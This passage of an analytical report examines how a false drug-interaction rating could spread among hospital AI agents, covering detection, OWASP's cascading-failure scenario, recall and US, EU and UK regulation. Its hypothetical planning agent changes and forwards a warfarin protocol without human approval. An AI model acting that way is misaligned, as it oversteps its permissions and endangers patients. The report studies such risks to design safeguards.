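where L is the likelihood, a measure of how well each explanation fits the counts. A high score suggests a real change. A lower alarm threshold finds changes sooner but also produces more false alarms.

A test of the method covered 14 alerts with 22 known changes, some of which were deliberate edits. The detection delay, averaged over all possible false-alarm rates, was 0.32 days, compared with 1.88 days for random scores. Random scores do fairly well on this measure because they raise an alarm nearly every day at the most lenient settings. A hospital would use much stricter settings, so its delays would be longer.

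The average delay depended heavily on the size of the change. When the researchers artificially halved the number of alerts, it was 0.57 days, compared with 2.36 for random scores. When they cut the number by a sixth, the delay was hardly better than chance, at 1.89 days compared with 2.19.

No single method seems to be enough. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six models on four alerts with known faults. Five models detected the faults in a children's lead-test reminder and a pneumococcal vaccine alert, and the sixth detected the fault in the amiodarone reminder.

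This evidence doesn't directly show how well monitoring would work for drug interactions. Kassakian and colleagues excluded interaction warnings, as did a recent Mayo Clinic study. But simple arithmetic shows that a hospital would need to count warnings for each drug pair separately. If it normally has 1,000 interaction warnings a day and loses the five for warfarin and co-trimoxazole, the total falls by 0.5%, far too little for these methods to detect. If it counts that pair separately, and the pair's warnings normally arrive at random, the probability of a day with none is about 1 in 150. The probability of two such days in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so the hospital could spot the problem on the second day.

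A missing warning is much harder to detect when the pair is rare. If the warning normally appears once a month at a hospital, three months without one could still happen by chance 5% of the time. Forty hospitals that pooled their counts would expect about nine warnings a week, so a week with none would be very suspicious. Pooling helps less during a limited release because fewer hospitals use the new rating. With only two, it would take about six weeks to reach the confidence that one hospital has after three months.

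An alarm also gives little information about the cause. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert about infection precautions at Mayo whose overrides rose sharply in April 2023. The technical group found no error in the alert's logic. The rise came at about the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which the Mayo team identified as one of several factors.

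Doctors' comments can supply the missing explanation, but hospitals may not get many. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, users typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overridden alerts. About 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

A hospital can also monitor the orders themselves. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial system that learns from past records which orders are usual for which patients and flags the exceptions. In one study, reviewers found that 75% of its alerts were valid according to the patients' charts and that 75% of those were clinically useful, or about 56 of every 100 alerts.

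MedAware's approach might catch a co-trimoxazole order for a patient on warfarin even after an error had entered the interaction database, because doctors would rarely have combined the two drugs in the past. But if the developers retrained the system on recent orders, a few months of bad prescribing could start to look normal.

### OWASP's warning signs and safeguards

OWASP's healthcare case lacks human review, and the most direct remedy would be to restore it before each hospital adopts a protocol. According to SC Media, OWASP warns that failures can spread between agents faster than people can reason about them, and lists rapid propagation as a symptom. If a person received a report only the next morning, 40 hospitals might already be using the protocol.

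Fast spread is a useful warning sign when agents pass guidance to one another, but less useful when they all get it from a shared source. A supplier's routine release may normally reach 40 hospitals on the same day. Spread between the customers of one cloud service is equally ambiguous, because a shared protocol is supposed to reach all of them.

Engineers have standard defences against cascading failures in other software. A circuit breaker cuts the connection to a component after too many errors, a rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time, and isolation stops one part of a system from changing another. A circuit breaker that counts technical errors would miss the false warfarin rating, because every lookup succeeds and every message has the correct format. The breaker would have to respond to a medical signal, such as several hospitals removing the same warning within an hour.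 A rate limit of one protocol change a day would still let this change through, but would give people more time to stop the next hospital from copying it.

Isolation is more promising. If hospital B's agent can only place an incoming protocol in a queue for review, the relay stops there until a person acts. But isolating hospitals from each other doesn't stop a false rating that they all download from the same supplier.

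OWASP's guide to agent threats and mitigations is written for language-model applications of every kind, so the hospital still has to decide which changes are dangerous. It needs pharmacists as well as security staff to do that.

### Recalling what the error left behind

The supplier can correct the database in minutes, but the changed protocols, the agents' stored notes and patients' open orders will remain. If 40 hospitals used the false rating for ten days and each course of co-trimoxazole lasted a week, about 1,400 of the 2,000 patients would still be taking it. They might need a different antibiotic, a lower warfarin dose or an urgent INR test. Some who had finished the course might need a test too.

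Finding all of this requires provenance records that run forwards as well as backwards. A pharmacist can use a backward record to trace a protocol to the database entry it came from. A forward record starts with the entry and lists everything derived from it, including protocol versions, agents' notes, messages to other hospitals, and orders. For the warfarin error, the forward record might list the supplier's release number, version 7 of hospital A's protocol, a note in the memory of the hospital's planning agent, the hospitals that received version 7, and the patients treated under it.

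Ordinary hospital software doesn't always keep a record of earlier versions. Kassakian and colleagues report that editing an alert in the Oregon hospital's system overwrote the previous version, which made it harder for them to trace suspicious patterns that might have begun years before. They suggested using the software's option to create a new record for each edit.

With good records, the recall could proceed roughly as follows:

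1. Stop agents from using or sending anything derived from the false rating.
2. Restore the last sound protocol, then add back any unrelated improvements made since.
3. Remove the agents' notes from use and correct discharge letters that repeat the claim.
4. Give clinicians a list of affected patients, with the most urgent first.
5. Get confirmation from every hospital that received the protocol, and follow up with those that don't reply.

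Deleting the bad copies completely could make the error harder to detect if it returns. Suppose hospital A deletes its protocol, but hospital C has already turned it into a lesson for other agents. That lesson could reach A months later and look like new, independent advice. It would be safer to keep a record of the withdrawn claim, marked as false, so that A's software can recognise it.

Wrong guidance is harder to recall once agents have paraphrased it. An agent might write "no adjustment needed" in one note and "suitable for anticoagulated patients" in another, and a search for the protocol's wording would miss both. The forward record would still list both notes if the software had saved a link to each one when the agent wrote it. Rebuilding those links later would require a search for every statement about the two drugs, which would probably miss some copies.

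### What the checks cost

The most obvious drawback is the time pharmacists would spend checking. If a weekly release lowered 200 ratings and each took five minutes to check, one hospital would need almost 17 hours a week. Forty hospitals would together need about 670 hours, mostly repeating the same checks. They could share a review team, but then one mistake by that team would affect them all. Two teams using different references would be a reasonable compromise.

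Much of the time would go on false alarms. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, a clinical pharmacy team reviewed alerts over 22 months and judged 56.0% of the critical ones and 75.8% of the others irrelevant, most often because the software performed poorly. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues had about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert to examine and took their findings to a panel of more than 30 experts. Eleven of those alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so the team could concentrate on a small number. A search for a rare missing warning can't be narrowed in the same way.

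Delay can also harm patients. Suppose the supplier's update is correct and adds a warning that the old database lacked. If two hospitals try it for ten days while the other 38 wait, doctors at those 38 will place

38 × 5 × 10 = 1,900 orders

without the new warning. This is exactly the number of orders that the limited release protected when the update was wrong.

Hospitals could reduce the delay from human review by letting new warnings take effect quickly and reviewing them afterwards, while still requiring approval before removing an old one. Doctors can notice a false warning more easily than a missing one, and they can usually override it. But hospitals would need to limit these fast additions, because an attacker could use them to flood doctors with warnings or steer patients away from a drug they need.

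The most drastic response to a suspected error is to switch off the decision support. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* gives some idea of what prescribers could lose by doing so. In a nine-month pilot, prescribers saw alerts about possibly unsuitable prescriptions for apixaban and rivaroxaban, two drugs that slow clotting, and changed the prescription in 83 of 243 cases (34.2%). Every group in the pilot had the alerts, so it can't show how many of those prescriptions a pharmacist would have corrected anyway, or whether any patient would have been harmed without the alerts.

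A hospital that finds one false rating usually has better options than losing all its warnings. It can restore the previous week's database, although that also removes the week's genuine corrections. Or it can correct the entry locally and revoke the agents' permission to change protocols, which keeps the other warnings in place while people work out how far the error has spread.

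## What medical-device, health-software and AI rules require

The law already requires some of these checks. The requirements depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. A device's manufacturer must meet safety requirements, control later changes and report serious incidents. For riskier devices, an outside body also examines the evidence before the product goes on sale. Most other hospital software is subject to lighter rules.

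### Which decision support US law exempts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software whose intended use meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a guideline.
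3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Its examples of exempt software include drug-interaction warnings and order sets that a clinician can choose from. An ordinary warning about warfarin and co-trimoxazole is therefore normally exempt, so the FDA does not examine its severity rating before hospitals use it.

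To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. Clinicians should also be able to see the software's sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using clinical studies but does not provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. The FDA considers it a device because a doctor could not check the ranking.

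This helps a doctor question advice that appears on the screen. It helps much less when a false severity rating removes a warning, because the doctor then has no recommendation to review. The FDA recognises this kind of error in its definition of automation bias, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. But in the guidance, this mostly affects urgent decisions, where a clinician has too little time to check and the software loses its exemption.

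The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the old version imposed conditions that the statute did not support. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one example, the software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The example doesn't list the patient's other drugs as an input, though a real product would presumably check them.

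### Applying US law to the agents

The exemption is for software that gives its advice to a health professional. A pharmacy agent that shows interaction warnings to a pharmacist probably qualifies, but one that reports only to another agent probably doesn't, because no professional receives its findings.

The planning agent is harder to classify. If it drafts a protocol change for a committee and shows its sources, it resembles the exempt order sets. If it makes the change itself, its supplier could argue that a doctor still reviews each order set before accepting it. That argument seems weak, because the doctor would see the order set without the deleted line, but not the rating that led to the deletion. But the statute refers to decisions about an individual patient, whereas a protocol covers everyone with a condition, and none of the FDA's examples involves software that rewrites protocols.

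The care-coordination agent might not be a device if it only passes on a finished document, because the same 2016 law exempts some software that merely transfers or stores health data.

The most relevant US rule for the hospital that receives the protocol comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Medicare's conditions of participation allow a hospital to use standing order sets and protocols only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them. The hospital must also show that they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines, and its staff must review them regularly. A hospital whose agent adopted an outside protocol without human review would appear to break this rule, even if the protocol was correct.

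Most American hospitals could not survive without Medicare's payments, so they have a strong reason to comply. But inspectors visit only periodically, and they would have to notice a missing approval. The rule also doesn't help if the hospital's own staff approve a false statement.

### Changes approved in advance

Device manufacturers normally need new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get it in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered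 changes without a new application for each one.

If the pharmacy agent is a medical device, its manufacturer could include weekly drug-data updates in the plan and promise to test each update on 500 dangerous drug pairs before release. If warfarin and co-trimoxazole were among those pairs, the test would stop the false rating.

The planning agent's work fits this arrangement less well. A plan covers changes to the device, but a protocol the agent writes is the device's output. An authorised agent could therefore rewrite a hundred protocols without departing from its plan, unless its authorised use ruled that out. If an outside company supplies the drug database as exempt software, that company needs no plan.

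### Sources in certified health records

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health-record software. Developers can choose whether to take part, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In a 2024 survey, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system.

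Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must be able to show where decision support came from, including who developed it and the research or guideline behind it. Developers that supply predictive tools, such as a sepsis risk score, must also manage the risks of those tools. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that these duties do not extend to predictive tools that hospitals develop or add themselves.

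Most of these requirements will end on December 28, 2026, when ONC's HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes both the source and risk-management requirements. Certified software will still support interaction checking and let users give feedback on decision support that relies on published evidence. ONC made these changes partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the source information.

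Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. They can still ask for this information in their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence and service agreements. A large hospital group could probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital would have less bargaining power.

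The loss of the required information may matter less than it seems, because that information named a guideline and a developer but did not have to list every protocol derived from one severity rating. A supplier that wants to keep its FDA exemption must still let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, so many suppliers will probably continue to show their sources.

ONC also plans for more automation. It intends future certification to cover interfaces that do more than read records, and it hopes developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as MCP. If agents could write to a hospital's records, it would be more important to reliably record where each entry came from. ONC did not adopt a proposal to clarify that its definitions of access to and use of health information cover autonomous AI systems. Its next proposed rule, HTI-6, could appear before the end of 2026 and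 may address AI oversight again.

### Permission to prescribe

Utah relaxed its own rules for its pilots of AI prescribing, but a state cannot waive federal device law. The FDA's guidance classifies software that gives patients treatment recommendations as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill is about prescriptions, so it would not give an agent authority over a hospital's protocols.

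In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, it suggests judging risk on two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that changed the protocol for patients on warfarin without approval would rate high on both.

According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, because nobody can test every possible input. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, with extra ones for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and would then have to perform well in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

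Benchmarks could be useful, but they would have to include bad data, because an agent that passes with a sound drug database might still fail with a corrupted one. Relying on later monitoring would be riskier, given how long missing warnings have gone unnoticed in ordinary software.

The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to any approach and is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That exclusion follows the statute, but it would also leave out an exempt drug database. In Law360's *FDA 'Competency'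 Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. U.S. states, not the FDA, traditionally license doctors.

### European Union

EU law is stricter about interaction warnings. In the 2017 Snitem case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an independent certifier, known as a notified body, must generally assess software that informs treatment decisions before it goes on sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

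The pharmacy agent would probably count as a medical device in the EU if it checked individual patients' drugs. The planning agent might not, because EU guidance on medical software excludes generic treatment pathways that are not directed at individual patients, and a protocol for urinary infections could fit that description. The planning agent could therefore face less regulation than the pharmacy agent, even though its mistakes would affect the most patients.

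The manufacturer of software that is a device needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Anyone else who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Hospitals have an exemption for devices they make and use themselves, but they must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, and they may not transfer the device to another legal entity. Hospital A therefore could not use this exemption to give its agent to hospital B. It is much less clear whether hospital A could let the agent send B a protocol.

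The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly.

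If the duties take effect, developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to keep logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. But the Act does not generally require a person to approve an action beforehand. A hospital might argue that its agent could install protocols overnight as long as a pharmacist could reverse them in the morning, although a regulator could well reject that argument for drugs like warfarin.

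The Act's monitoring duty applies more directly to the spread of wrong guidance. A developer must collect data on how its system performs after sale and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could require the developer of hospital A's agent to study what happens to the protocols the agent sends, but the developer might not be able to see hospital B's logs.

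### United Kingdom

England has two mandatory standards for building and installing health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and it must revisit both documents when the system changes.

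Under DCB0160, a hospital that let its agent receive protocols from elsewhere would need to consider what could happen if one was wrong. Its safety officer could then require a pharmacist to approve every incoming change. Of these rules, DCB0160 probably comes closest to addressing the OWASP scenario. But it relies on the hospital to foresee the hazard, and a busy officer might assess the connection once and then treat each protocol as routine data.

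The MHRA, which ordered TPP to disable the QRISK2 calculator, regulates medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. Many decision-support products are still in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare their own compliance. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock programme, which lets companies test difficult products under the regulator's supervision.

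### Harm between products

The table applies the American and EU rules to the scenario. The entries are interpretations because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacy agent** | Exempt if a professional can review its warnings; probably a device if it reports only to agents | Probably a device if it checks individual patients' drugs |
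| **Planning agent** | Probably exempt if it drafts for a committee; unclear if it changes protocols itself | Possibly not a device, because a protocol is not directed at one patient |
| **Care-coordination agent** | Possibly not a device if it only sends documents | Probably not a device if it only sends documents |
| **Receiving hospital** | Must have its staff approve protocols under Medicare's rules | May become a manufacturer if it modifies a device; approval of protocols depends on national rules |

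Even if every agent counted as a medical device, regulators would mostly assess each one separately. The pharmacy agent could correctly report what its database contains, the planning agent could apply the rating it received, and the care-coordination agent could deliver the right file. All three might pass their tests, because the danger comes from connecting them to each other and to a false rating.

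A hospital can also change what an agent does without editing the supplier's code, for example by rewriting the prompt, connecting a different drug database or letting the agent save order sets. The supplier may never find out. In England the hospital would have to reassess the risk, and in the EU it could become the manufacturer of the modified device. US rules are less clear, because the FDA mainly regulates companies that sell devices and usually leaves their use to hospitals and doctors.

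Incident reports may not reveal the connection either. In the US, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties do not cover exempt software. In the EU, device manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if a patient has died. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents.

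Suppose the false rating affects 2,000 orders at 40 hospitals, as in the earlier illustration, and one in 50 of those patients has a serious bleed. That would mean 40 bleeds, an average of one per hospital. Warfarin is well known for causing bleeding, so each hospital could reasonably record its case as an ordinary side effect. Even if all 40 reported it, an analyst could link the cases only if the reports named the drug pair and the database release.

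### Who could be liable

The supplier, either hospital or a doctor could face a claim if a patient bled. The American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents in October 2026. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework would divide accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, the supplier would answer for the false entry, hospital A for letting an agent rewrite and send the protocol, and hospital B for adopting it unchecked. The doctor who used the new order set would have had the least control.

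Courts may put more of the blame on the doctor. Prictor analysed a similar case under Australian law. In her hypothetical example, a drug database lists beta-blockers separately from drugs that combine alpha-blocker and beta-blocker effects. A software engineer wrongly assumes that the combined drugs appear in both groups. The software therefore advises starting a beta-blocker for a patient who already takes a combined drug after a heart attack. The clinician follows the advice, and the patient dies of an overdose.

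Prictor concludes that a court would probably find the clinician had breached their duty of care, because respected doctors would be unlikely to testify that relying completely on software is competent practice. The patient's family would find it harder to sue the developer for negligence, because they would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

This reasoning depends on a clinician who could have checked. A court might expect a doctor to know that warfarin interacts with co-trimoxazole, but it could hardly expect a doctor to know about an obscure interaction. If an agent placed the order, there might be no clinician to blame, and the claim would probably focus on the hospital that gave the agent permission. In the United States, if the hospital lacked an approval required by Medicare's rules, that could be useful evidence against it.

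A stricter EU Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, so an injured patient will not have to prove negligence. But it does not cover information as such. Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A supplier might argue that a wrong severity rating is also just bad information. The patient's lawyers would reply that the rating controls whether the software gives a warning, which makes it more like a faulty component than a newspaper column.

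### Whether existing law is enough

Hospitals and suppliers could reasonably argue that they need no new law. Medicare already requires people to approve protocols, and DCB0160 requires English hospitals to control the risks of connecting their software. The FDA can regulate many agents that act without a professional. Hospitals also have reason to keep a person in charge because they could face negligence claims. In OWASP's scenario, an American hospital would have to ignore a rule that already applies to it, so better enforcement might achieve more than a second rule. Lawmakers could also easily get the details wrong when writing rules for hospital networks that may not exist yet.

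This argument is fairly convincing for relay spread, because a hospital that follows the existing rules would stop the protocol when it arrived. It is weaker for shared-source spread, because Medicare's rule covers protocols but not each severity rating in a weekly database release, and an American supplier of exempt software has no duty to tell the FDA about a wrong rating. Liability helps only if someone connects a patient's bleed with the database.

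A narrow law could address much of this without treating every drug database as a device. It could require suppliers to notify all their customers promptly when they find a dangerous error, and require each hospital to warn any other hospitals that received guidance based on that error. The hospitals' duty would depend on the forward provenance records described earlier.
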